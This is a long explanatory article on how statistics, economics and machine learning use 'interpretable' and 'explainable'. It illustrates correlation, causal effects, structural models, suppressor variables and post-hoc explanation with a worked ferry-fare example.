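# What "interpretable" and "explainable" mean in statistics, economics and machine learning

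## What can a model be asked to explain?

In statistics, economics and machine learning, a model is a mathematical description of how quantities vary together, or of how one of them is produced. A bank uses a model to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a finance ministry uses one to work out how a tax would affect sales. People in all three fields call some models "interpretable" or "explainable" and complain that others are neither, but they do not all mean the same thing by these words.

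Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" differently even within a single field. The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that some physicists call a model interpretable when a person can hold all of it in mind at once, while others want to be able to alter its parts in a targeted way. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) write in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that machine-learning researchers do not agree on what an explanation is or on when a model counts as interpretable.

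In *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami interpreted three programs that play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go as economic models of a player. Economists' structural models derive behaviour from people's goals, beliefs and constraints, and Igami held that their results have a meaning "above and beyond the basic notions of causation and correlation". He suggested that this "structural interpretability" could guide a formal definition, but he did not give one. His suggestion raises three questions, and the answers depend on what someone wants explained. What do "interpretable" and "explainable" mean in statistics, economics and machine learning? Do structural models explain more than correlations and causal effects do? Can anyone define structural interpretability, or a rival to it, precisely enough to give explainable AI (the branch of machine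 learning that tries to account for what trained models do) a formal target?

### Four things to explain

In an invented example, a company runs a ferry between a mainland town and an island. It charges €12 in winter, when 200 people cross each day, and €20 in summer, when 500 do. Its records cover one year, split equally between summer and winter days.

The records are the **data**, a list of days, each with a fare and a passenger count. A person may only want a description of the list. For example, the average fare is €16, the average count is 350, and days with high fares also have many passengers. This last fact is a correlation, a tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together (or move in opposite directions) across a set of records.

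The **data-generating process** is the real process that produced the records, and nobody observes all of it. Here it includes holidaymakers, islanders going to the dentist, the weather, and the company's habit of charging more when it expects a crowd.

An analyst now draws a straight line through the records:

predicted passengers = −250 + 37.5 × fare

This formula is a **fitted model**. Its parameters, −250 and 37.5, are the numbers that the analyst (or a computer) adjusts until the predictions match the data as closely as possible. The whole formula is a prediction function, a rule that takes inputs and returns a predicted outcome. It predicts the outcome exactly for every day in the records.

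Lastly, a person may want an explanation of only **one output** of the model, much as a refused loan applicant wants to know about one refusal. For example, they may ask why the line gives 575 passengers for a fare of €22. That question has several answers. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates methods that trace an output to the model's inputs, to its training examples, and to its internal components. For the ferry, these would be the fare of €22, the busy summer days that tilted the line upwards, and the parameter 37.5.

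Bordt and colleagues treat these objects mathematically in the same way. They use "statistic" to mean any rule that turns something complicated into a number or a short list of numbers. A statistic can summarise a data set, the probability distribution the data came from, or a function such as the fitted line, if necessary at one chosen input. An average and an explanation of a single prediction therefore have much the same form but summarise different things. However, a probability distribution does not fully describe a process, because two processes can generate identical records and still react differently when somebody changes the ferry fare.

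### Correlation, cause and structure on the ferry

Suppose the company considers raising the summer fare from €20 to €22. The line predicts 575 passengers, 75 more than now, but no ferry manager would expect a higher fare to attract more passengers. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, describe the same problem with air tickets. Fares are high around holidays because demand is high, so someone analysing the data naively would conclude that raising fares increases sales.

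To find out how the fare affects passenger numbers, the company has to intervene. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. The next summer, the company tosses a coin each morning and charges €20 on heads and €22 on tails. It carries an average of 500 passengers on the €20 days and 450 on the €22 days. A causal effect is the change in an outcome that results from setting a variable to a new value. The coin toss is unrelated to holidays or weather, so the causal effect of the €2 rise is a loss of 50 passengers a day. The experiment also supports a counterfactual, which is a statement about what would happen under conditions that did not occur. If the company had charged €22 throughout the previous summer, about 50 fewer people a day would have crossed.

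The algebra of Hartford and colleagues shows where the line went wrong. In a version simplified for the ferry, the number of passengers y depends on the fare p and on everything else, e:

y = g(p) + e

Let g(p) be 750 − 25p, and let e be +250 in summer and −250 in winter. These values give back the 500 and the 200 in the records. A prediction function trained on the records estimates the average of y at each fare that occurred, which is

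E[y | p] = g(p) + E[e | p]

where E[e | p] stands for the average of e on days with fare p. Between the €12 days and the €20 days, g falls by 200 and e rises by 500. Passengers therefore rise by 300, or 37.5 for each euro. An intervention changes p and leaves e alone, and its effect is −25 for each euro. More records of the same sort would not help, since a further thousand years of €12 winters and €20 summers would produce the same line. Nor would it help to give the model the season as a second input, because within a season the fare never changed.

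A company that cannot randomize may still find a substitute. Hartford and colleagues give the example of fuel prices, which move air fares for reasons unrelated to how many people want to fly. Economists call such a variable an instrument. As Athey (2019) notes in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, a causal model estimated this way often predicts outcomes much worse than an ordinary regression does, but economists typically accept this to get an unbiased estimate of the effect. Good prediction therefore doesn't show that a model has the causal effect right, since the ferry line fits perfectly but has the wrong sign.

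The coin toss shows that 50 people stay at home, but not why. A structural account starts from the travellers' preferences. Suppose that 1,000 people consider the crossing on a summer day. Each has a willingness to pay, v, which is the most they would give for it, and these amounts are spread evenly between €0 and €40. Economists would represent each person's preferences by a utility, a number that is higher for options the person prefers. The utility of crossing at price p is v − p, the utility of staying at home is 0, and each person chooses the option with the higher utility. At €20, the 500 people with v above 20 cross, and at €22, 450 do. The account matches the experiment and gives a reason for the result, which is that 50 people value the crossing at between €20 and €22.

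It can also reach a case that the experiment cannot. The company is thinking of a route from a second town down the coast, a voyage of 90 minutes where the present one takes 60. There are no records for this route and nobody has experimented with its fare. But suppose that breakdowns in the second summer sometimes forced the company to run a slower boat, which took 80 minutes at the usual €20, and that 400 people crossed on those days. Twenty extra minutes lost 100 passengers, as many as a €4 fare rise would lose. A minute on board therefore weighs as much with travellers as 20 cents, and the utility of crossing becomes

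v − 0.20 × (minutes − 60) − p

Each traveller would pay €6 to avoid the extra half hour on the new route, so at a fare of €14 a person goes if v is at least 20. If 400 people a day in the second town consider the trip and their tastes resemble those in the first town, 200 will buy a ticket.

Those two ifs carry much of the weight. The forecast also assumes that everybody dislikes a minute at sea equally, and that fare and time are all that matter. The coin toss required none of this. Should the second town turn out to have a good beach of its own, the figure of 200 will be wrong, and nothing in the company's existing records would have given warning. (How far choices can reveal goals at all is the problem of identification, a large subject in its own right.)

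The economist Daniel McFadden describes a real forecast of this kind in Access Magazine. His team predicted the use of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's electric railway, before it opened. They surveyed individual travellers and modelled each one's choice as self-interest combined with varied tastes. They forecast that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2 per cent. The official forecast, based loosely on a model of flows between city zones, was about 15 per cent. McFadden adds that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. One accurate forecast is therefore rather weak evidence for the structure of the model behind it, since parts of that structure can still be wrong.

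### Explaining with a model and explaining a model

We can explain the line's earlier output of 575 by comparing it with the output for an average fare. The average fare in the first year's records was €16, for which the line gives 350 passengers. The fare entered was €6 higher, and each extra euro adds 37.5 passengers, so the fare accounts for the other 225. This is a small example of a post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model that a separate method produces afterwards. More specifically, it is a feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its part in the output. The explanation is complete and correct for the line, but it gets travellers' behaviour backwards, because higher fares don't attract passengers.

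Explaining a model means accounting for what the fitted function does, while explaining with a model means using it to account for something in the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) calls these tasks model audit and scientific inference, and says researchers must not conflate them. An auditor may care how a model treats an impossible combination of inputs, or what a single internal component does. A scientist wants only those properties of the model that correspond to something in the phenomenon. The paper adds that even these reveal associations but not causes unless the scientist makes further assumptions.

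In a simple model it is easy to overlook the difference, because the same parameter seems to serve both purposes. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example with school grades in Portugal, on a scale from 0 to 20. A straight line predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and 0.77 more for each point above that average. The 0.77 describes the line, and it is also an estimate of how strongly the two grades go together among pupils. They then replace the line with a neural network, a prediction function built in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple curved or kinked function to the next layer. With three layers the formula is

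prediction = σ₃(W₃σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

where x holds the inputs, the Ws hold the weights, the bs hold the constants and the σs are the curved or kinked functions. The network's mean squared error on fresh data was 8.9, against 16.0 for the line, although the contest was uneven: the network had all the available facts about each pupil and the line had one. No weight in the network has a reading like that of the 0.77. A large weight in W₁ may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it alone, depending on all the others. The authors' remedy is to examine the function as a whole, for instance by averaging its predictions over all pupils with a given grade in Portuguese.

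The numbers in an explanation depend on whether it is meant to describe the model or the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of an attribution method that borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. One version treats the inputs as unrelated, and the other takes their correlations into account. Using American health-survey records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index. The first version gave body mass index no credit, while the second gave it some, though the model never used it. That credit is an error if the goal is to audit the model, but a reasonable answer if the goal is to learn which measurements carry information about mortality.

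Chen and colleagues then tried each version on a task suited to it. With a model of loan defaults, they had hypothetical applicants reset the features ranked most important to the average, and the predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the first version. This test measured only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show who would actually repay. They also used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version identified more of the 40 than the first. Because the response was simulated, they knew which genes mattered and could check the results, but the simulated biology was far simpler than the real one.

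The two tasks remain distinct even when a model is highly accurate. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a model can be right on every example in a data set and still have learned features other than those that determined the labels. The ferry line is an example of this.

Freiesleben and colleagues trace the long controversies over how to define a feature's importance to this unsettled choice of task, and their diagnosis also fits disputes over vocabulary. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, writes largely about the social sciences and defines explaining as causal explanation. A theory there posits a function F that links causes to effects, and the researcher wants a fitted function f as close to F as possible. A machine-learning researcher who explains f has not yet explained anything in her sense. At the other extreme, *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method that estimates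 attribution scores from data and predictions alone, without access to the model, and an auditor might well refuse to call its output an explanation of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that authors still use "interpretability", "explanation" and "attribution" interchangeably, and names mistaking attributions for causal effects as a major source of error where the stakes are high.

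Igami's proposal is about using a model to explain things. He warns against confusing it with explaining neural networks, which he regards as flexible formulas with no economic meaning of their own, but the quantity that a network estimates, such as the average professional's strategy at Go, may have economic meaning.

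## What do statisticians mean by an interpretable model?

Statisticians often say that a model "explains" a percentage of the variance in an outcome, and this is the weakest sense in which they use the word. Variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The percentage is a statistic called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

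R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the mean and 1 for a model that predicts every outcome exactly. The straight line through the ferry company's first-year records has an R² of 1, so in this sense the fare explains 100 per cent of the variation in passenger numbers, even though the line gives the wrong direction for the effect of raising the fare.

Conversely, a model can estimate a causal effect correctly and still have a very low R². The company's coin-toss experiment gave averages of 500 passengers at €20 and 450 at €22. Suppose that weather and other chance events make the daily count vary around these averages with a variance of 10,000 (a typical deviation of 100 passengers). The fare moves the average 25 to either side of 475, which adds 25² = 625 to the variance. The R² is then 625/10,625, or about 6 per cent. R² also doesn't show which variable affects the other. With a single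 input, it equals the square of the correlation, so it stays the same if the fare and passenger numbers swap roles as input and outcome.

Shmueli therefore treats R² as a measure of association, not causation. She also criticises researchers who use it to claim predictive power, among them ecologists studying forest beetles. They calculate it on the data used to fit the model, so it tends to overstate how well the model performs on new cases. The Berkeley statistician Breiman (2001) writes in *Statistical Modeling* that using too many parameters can inflate R², and that for years many users of regression checked nothing else.

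### Holding the other variables fixed

The coefficients of a regression offer more detail than R² does. A linear regression has the form

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

and the usual reading of b₁ is the change in the expected outcome when x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. Shmueli discusses a study by Lucking-Reiley and colleagues of 461 coin auctions on eBay. They regressed the logarithm of the final price on the coin's book value, the minimum bid, the use of a secret reserve price, the length of the auction in days, and the seller's positive and negative ratings. The coefficient on length compares auctions that agree in everything else on this list and differ in length by a day. The researchers concluded that choosing a longer auction raises the price.

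This reading assumes that the formula has the right shape, so that an extra day raises the price of a cheap coin and an expensive one by the same percentage. The causal conclusion also assumes that nothing outside the formula varies with the length of the auction. The researchers had no measure of how attractive the photographs and descriptions were. If sellers with better photographs tend to run longer auctions, the coefficient for auction length also includes the photographs' effect on price.

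The choice of which variables to hold fixed also matters. The researchers left out the number of bidders because the bidders' own choices determine it. Including it would also have hidden any gain from longer auctions attracting more bidders.

Shmueli conjectures that social scientists almost always test causal hypotheses by fitting models of association to observational data. They justify this by saying that the theory supplies the causality. If so, a causal interpretation of a coefficient is only as sound as the theory behind it. Breiman describes a university study that regressed salaries on gender and on measures of academic performance such as papers published and teaching record. The coefficient on gender was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and people accepted this as strong evidence of sex discrimination.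 Breiman objects that the analysts concentrated on the model and neglected to ask whether the data could answer the question.

Some interpretations of a coefficient omit the clause about the other variables. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* says that a positive weight, or coefficient, on a feature in a linear model of a brain signal means that higher values of the feature go with higher values of the signal. This interpretation is safe when the features are uncorrelated, but when they are correlated, a feature can have a large weight even if it has no relation to the outcome.

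### A large weight on an uninformative input

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give two examples of this. The simpler one fits a faulty kitchen scale. Let Y be the true weight of a parcel, X₂ the number of grams by which the scale reads low that day, and X₁ the number on the display:

X₁ = Y − X₂

The fault has nothing to do with what is on the scale, so X₂ is independent of Y. The best linear prediction of the parcel's weight is nevertheless

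predicted Y = 1 × X₁ + 1 × X₂

and it is exact. A 500-gram parcel on a scale that reads 20 grams low shows 480, and 480 + 20 = 500. Both inputs have a weight of 1, but someone who knew only X₂ would know nothing about the parcel. Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the target that improves prediction by removing noise from another input.

The phrase "holding the other variables fixed" is still literally correct here. Among parcels that show 480 grams, those weighed with a 30-gram fault are 10 grams heavier than those weighed with a 20-gram fault. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, describes a suppressor as independent of the target but dependent on it once the other feature is known. It would be wrong to conclude that heavier parcels tend to be weighed on worse scales, or that adjusting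 the scale would change the parcel. Making the scale read another 10 grams low would not even change the prediction, because X₁ would fall by 10 and X₂ would rise by 10. Haufe and colleagues therefore question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

In their other example the prediction is imperfect. Cases belong to two equally common groups, y = +1 and y = −1, and there are two measurements:

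x₁ = y + u₁
x₂ = u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are normally distributed noise with variances s₁² and s₂² and a correlation of c. Only x₁ contains anything about the group. The best rule computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 whenever the total is positive. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the weights from the standard formula for two normal groups with the same spread:

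w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The average measurements in the two groups are μ₊ = (1, 0) and μ₋ = (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0). Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the noise, with rows (s₁², c·s₁s₂) and (c·s₁s₂, s₂²). Its inverse has rows (s₂², −c·s₁s₂) and (−c·s₁s₂, s₁²), all divided by s₁²s₂²(1 − c²). Multiplying the inverse by (2, 0) leaves only its first column, so w₁ is proportional to s₂² and w₂ to −c·s₁s₂. Hence

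w₂ / w₁ = −c·s₁ / s₂

Someone who sees x₂ knows u₂, so their best guess of u₁ is c(s₁/s₂) times u₂. The rule subtracts this guess from x₁.

With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the uninformative measurement has slightly more weight, in absolute size, than the informative one. This weight is useful because it cuts the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288 and raises the share of correct predictions from about 87 to about 97 per cent, even though x₂ alone would predict no better than chance. With s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, the uninformative measurement has about twice the weight of the informative one, so ranking the inputs by weight would put the uninformative one first.

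Both examples are artificial, so they show that the usual reading can fail but not how often it does. Haufe and colleagues believe that suppressors are widespread. They give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is high. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, list correlated inputs among the reasons why researchers struggle to interpret the weights of linear models in brain imaging. But the 2021 simulation study describes the influence of suppressors on real explanations as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

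The formula alone doesn't show whether each input contributes information of its own, because data produced in different ways can lead to the same formula. Suppose a courier weighs a box and its contents separately on a good scale, and Y is the total weight. The best prediction is again 1 × X₁ + 1 × X₂, but now each input does contribute its own information.

Data can help to tell them apart. Haufe's remedy, called the pattern, multiplies the weights by the covariances of the inputs, and this gives the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the two-group example the result for x₂ is

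c·s₁s₂·w₁ + s₂²·w₂ = 0

so the suppressor drops out. The calculation needs the data as well as the model, though, and yields only associations. It cannot show whether x₁ is a cause of y or a symptom. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a simple model has no unambiguous interpretation for someone who doesn't know the distribution of its data or the process behind them. They allow that a model with few inputs leaves less to investigate.

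### Substantive and empirical models

Statisticians had long distinguished models by how much of this background knowledge they contain. In *Role of Models in Statistical Analysis*, Cox (1990) separates several roles for probability models, including "substantive" and "empirical" ones. Broadly, a substantive model represents a theory of the process that produced the data, while an empirical model represents a pattern in the data without deriving it from such a theory. In *Model Specification*, Lehmann (1990) examines a similar division between explanatory and empirical models, which Jerzy Neyman, George Box and others had already discussed.

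In the ferry example, the straight line is an empirical model, and its parameters summarise the records. The account of travellers' willingness to pay is a substantive model. Its parameter, the 20 cents that a traveller would pay to save a minute, is meant to be a fact about travellers, and it is false if the account is false.

Breiman describes two cultures of statistical modeling. In the "data modeling" culture, a statistician assumes that a random process of known form generated the data, estimates its parameters, and checks the fit with a pass-or-fail test. In the "algorithmic modeling" culture, the analyst treats the process as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in the first culture and 2 per cent in the second.

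His sympathies came from thirteen years as a consultant. In one project for the American environmental regulator, he had to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum (a record of the fragments into which it breaks). He had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set 5,000 aside for testing. The standard statistical methods were hard to adapt to spectra of varying length, but he succeeded with a decision tree, a model that predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions. The team wrote 1,500 candidate questions based on what chemists knew about chlorine, and the resulting tree was right about 95 per cent of the time. An earlier attempt to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles with large linear regressions on more than 450 weather variables had failed because it produced too many false alarms.

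Breiman grants that the great advantage of a data model is the "simple and understandable picture" it gives of how inputs relate to outcomes. This is what he means by interpretability, but he doubts that the picture describes nature accurately. If the model imitates nature poorly, conclusions drawn from its parameters may be wrong, and the standard checks often fail to reveal the problem. He simulated a regression with seven inputs and gradually made the true relationship more nonlinear. The usual tests did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

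He also saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy. His advice, which Shmueli quotes, was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He held that an algorithmic model can provide more reliable information than a data model about how inputs and outcomes are related.

### Several models that fit equally well

Breiman's most lasting objection is that two competent statisticians can fit different models to the same data, find that both fit, and reach different conclusions about the mechanism that produced the data. He named this multiplicity of good models after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

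*The myth of interpretability of econometric models*, a Freakonometrics blog post, gives a simulated example of an insurer with 100,000 drivers. Each driver has a hidden level of risk, which age and latitude both measure with slight noise. In a regression of the number of claims on age alone, the coefficient is 0.98, and the remaining errors appear unrelated to latitude. The insurer would conclude that age matters and location doesn't. A regression on latitude alone also gives a coefficient of 0.98, and this time age appears irrelevant. The two models are practically tied on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, with scores of 51,013.39 and 51,013.15.

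When both inputs enter the regression, each coefficient falls to about 0.49. These coefficients can still be interpreted, although Freakonometrics regards the change as a loss of interpretability. In the simulation, age and latitude measure the same hidden risk equally accurately, so the best estimate of that risk is close to their average, which gives each a weight of about half. The combined model also fits better than either single-input model. Each of its coefficients is about eight times its standard error (the typical sampling error of the estimate), so the earlier check of the remaining errors had missed a real contribution. An insurer who knew how the data arose could read the combined model correctly, but one who had only the records might mistake age and latitude for two separate causes of accidents.

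One response to multiplicity is to consider many models instead of choosing one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in a 2019 paper that Wilming and colleagues cite, study a variable's importance across an entire class of prediction models. For the insurer, the coefficient on age would range from 0 in the latitude-only model to 0.98 in the age-only model. This range shows how much the coefficient depends on a choice between those two models that the data don't settle, but it doesn't identify causes.

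Breiman's critics accepted much of his diagnosis but disagreed with his priorities. According to *Remembering Leo Breiman*, Cox compared the paper to a good caricature, with enough truth in it to provoke thought. The blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020) quotes Cox's reply that fit "is not the primary basis for model choice" and the statistician Bradley Efron's statement that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient". Efron thought that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes.

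In a retrospective essay, *The Two Cultures*, Robert Kass also argues that Breiman held statistical models to an unattainable standard by demanding that they represent well-established mechanisms. This is a fair point about empirical models, which can be useful without representing any mechanism, but it does not justify interpreting a coefficient of such a model as a causal effect.

The argument has continued. Mad (Data) Scientist's *Efron Updates breiman's "two cultures" essay* treats Efron's June 2020 essay as a successor to Breiman's. In economics the two cultures now mix a good deal, and researchers use machine-learning algorithms for parts of an analysis guided by a causal or structural model.

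### When a wrong model predicts better

Breiman wanted to judge models by their predictions. Shmueli shows why this cannot identify the true model, even when the true model is among the candidates. For a new case, the expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = Var(Y) + Bias² + Var(f̂)

Var(Y) is the noise that would remain if the analyst knew the true relationship. Bias is the error from giving the model the wrong form. Var(f̂) is the error from estimating the model on a limited sample, and it tends to grow with the number of parameters. An analyst who wants to explain tries to keep bias small, while one who wants to predict tries to keep the sum of all three terms small and may accept some bias if that reduces the estimation error by more.

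The coin-toss summer illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the company has records of only ten days, five at each fare, and the daily variance is still 10,000. A forecaster who ignores the fare and always predicts the average has a squared bias of 625 and an estimation variance of 10,000/10 = 1,000, for a total of 1,625. One who uses the correct model has no bias, but estimating two parameters instead of one doubles the estimation variance to 2,000, so the wrong model predicts better. With 16 days of records the two models tie, and with 90 the correct model has the lower total, about 222 against 736.

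Shmueli gives the general condition for linear models, which Wu, Harris and McAuley had proved. Leaving out q inputs improves prediction when

qσ² > β₂ᵀX₂ᵀ(I − H₁)X₂β₂

On the left, σ² is the variance of the noise. On the right, X₂ holds the values of the omitted inputs, β₂ holds their true coefficients, and the matrix I − H₁ removes whatever the remaining inputs can reproduce. The right-hand side therefore measures the part of the omitted inputs' contribution that the remaining inputs cannot replace. The wrong model predicts better when the data are noisy, the omitted coefficients are small, the inputs are highly correlated, the sample is small, or the omitted inputs vary little.

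The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, produced a related result. Shmueli reports that one of the leading teams tried adding facts about actors and directors. The team believed these facts could explain some of the viewers' behaviour, but they did not improve the accuracy of its well-tuned models. Knowing which films a person had chosen to rate did help, whatever the ratings were.

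Shmueli recommends that researchers report explanatory and predictive power separately, since a model can have much of one and little of the other. She calls a model interpretable if a researcher can easily link it to a causal theory, while Breiman's test is whether it gives a simple picture. The formula for the kitchen scale is very simple, but it meets Shmueli's standard only for someone who knows about the fault.

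Some social scientists use the two terms differently. Vowels (2021), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, criticizes researchers for mixing causal and predictive interpretations of their results, and offers "explainability" as an alternative way to gain insight from predictive models. In this usage, interpreting a model means drawing conclusions about the world from it, and explaining it means accounting for its predictions. Shmueli instead uses "explaining" for the task that concerns the world. A psychologist who claims to have "explained" a regression of salaries might therefore have tested a theory of pay, or only worked out which inputs drive the regression's predictions.

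## What do interpretable and explainable mean in machine learning?

Breiman advised finding an accurate model first and understanding it afterwards. By the mid-2010s machine-learning researchers had very accurate models, many of them neural networks, and people were starting to use them in medicine, finance and the criminal justice system. Many researchers promised interpretability in their papers, but few defined it. Lipton (2016) examined this literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that the word covered several different ideas.

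### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divided these ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else a person can learn from a trained model.

He described transparency at three levels. The strictest is simulatability, which means a person can use the inputs and parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether anyone can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

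The ferry company's line, −250 + 37.5 × fare, is transparent at all three levels. Anyone can compute its output by hand, the fare is in euros, the 37.5 is in passengers per euro, and only one line fits the records best. A model can therefore be fully transparent in Lipton's sense and still mislead a manager who wants to raise the fare.

Other models pass at one level but fail at another. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions before each prediction can have more than a million end points (2²⁰). A person could easily follow one case through it but could not survey the whole tree, so Lipton suggests two notions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction. A linear model with thousands of inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but nobody can hold the whole model in mind.

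For this reason Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs that have no plain meaning. Its weights can also change with the choice of inputs. For example, a model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

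Post-hoc methods include verbal explanations, pictures of what a network has learned, and past cases that the model treats as similar to the current one, such as other tumours. These can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since how someone makes a decision may differ from how they justify it. He also warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but false. In one project, researchers trained a second model to describe a game-playing program's strategy in the words human players had used for their own, so the descriptions may sound right regardless of what the program is doing.

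### Interpretability as something to test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition makes explaining a part of interpretability, so it gives no reason to distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable". It also makes interpretability depend on an audience, so researchers can test it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that researchers had until then largely judged interpretability by intuition. They would declare that a class of models, such as short lists of rules, was interpretable and then look for the best model in that class.

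Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses using the explanations. A human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a measurable stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree. It makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in works.

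Most people who saw the ferry formula and a fare of €18 could work out that the line predicts 425 passengers, so the line would do well on the second human-grounded task. But that task measures only whether people can predict the model's output, not whether the output is correct.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggested a way to discover what interpretability consists of. Researchers would make a table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, and record how well each method worked on each task. They would then use matrix factorization, which summarises each row and column by a few numbers, to find out which tasks need similar explanations. The numbers might reflect how much time users have or how expert they are. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that the table would be expensive to fill in, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

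### Facts and foils

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) thought researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations, and surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. He adopted an existing definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. An observer can gain that understanding from an explanation or from a model that makes decisions in an easily understood way.

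Miller's best-known conclusion is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened rather than Q. P is called the fact, and Q, the outcome they expected or had in mind, is called the foil. Miller gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. In his simplified scheme, beetles and flies both have six legs and two wings, but a beetle has two eyes and a fly has five. A spider has eight legs. If someone asks why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider, "it has six legs" is a sufficient answer. If they ask why it shows a beetle rather than a fly, the answer has to mention the eyes.

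A contrastive answer can be short because it leaves out everything that the fact and the foil have in common. But people often don't mention the foil, so a program must guess it. The earlier explanation of the ferry line's output of 575 passengers also had a foil, the 350 passengers that the line gives for the average fare. A manager who had last summer's €20 fare in mind would want an explanation of a difference of only 75 passengers.

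*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) credits Miller's review with starting a new line of research, but says people often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual explanation identifies a minimal change to the inputs that would alter the outcome, while a contrastive one explains the difference between two outcomes. The two are harder to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, such as a loan being granted or refused.

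Philosophers disagree about whether all explanations are contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and holds that, even if they are, traditional theories could account for this. Miller himself cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that curious people also ask how something came about without comparing it to an alternative. His review deals mainly with everyday explanations of particular events, so it is more useful for explaining a decision to a refused loan applicant than for describing a whole model to an auditor.

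### Interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses "interpretable" and "explainable" for rival approaches. In her account, designers restrict the form of an interpretable model so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the subject. For example, they might require a predicted risk to rise with one of the inputs. She defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. An explanation, in the usage she criticises, is a second model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. She notes that "explanation" here refers to how a model works, not to how the world works.

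Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, because a second model that agreed with the black box in every respect would make the black box unnecessary. Matching the outputs is also not enough, because two models can compute the same outputs in different ways. The rule "500 passengers in summer, 200 in winter" reproduces the ferry line's output for every day in the company's records, but the line doesn't use the season. At a summer fare of €22, the rule gives 500 and the line gives 575. The rule lacks faithfulness, which is agreement between an explanation and what the model computes.

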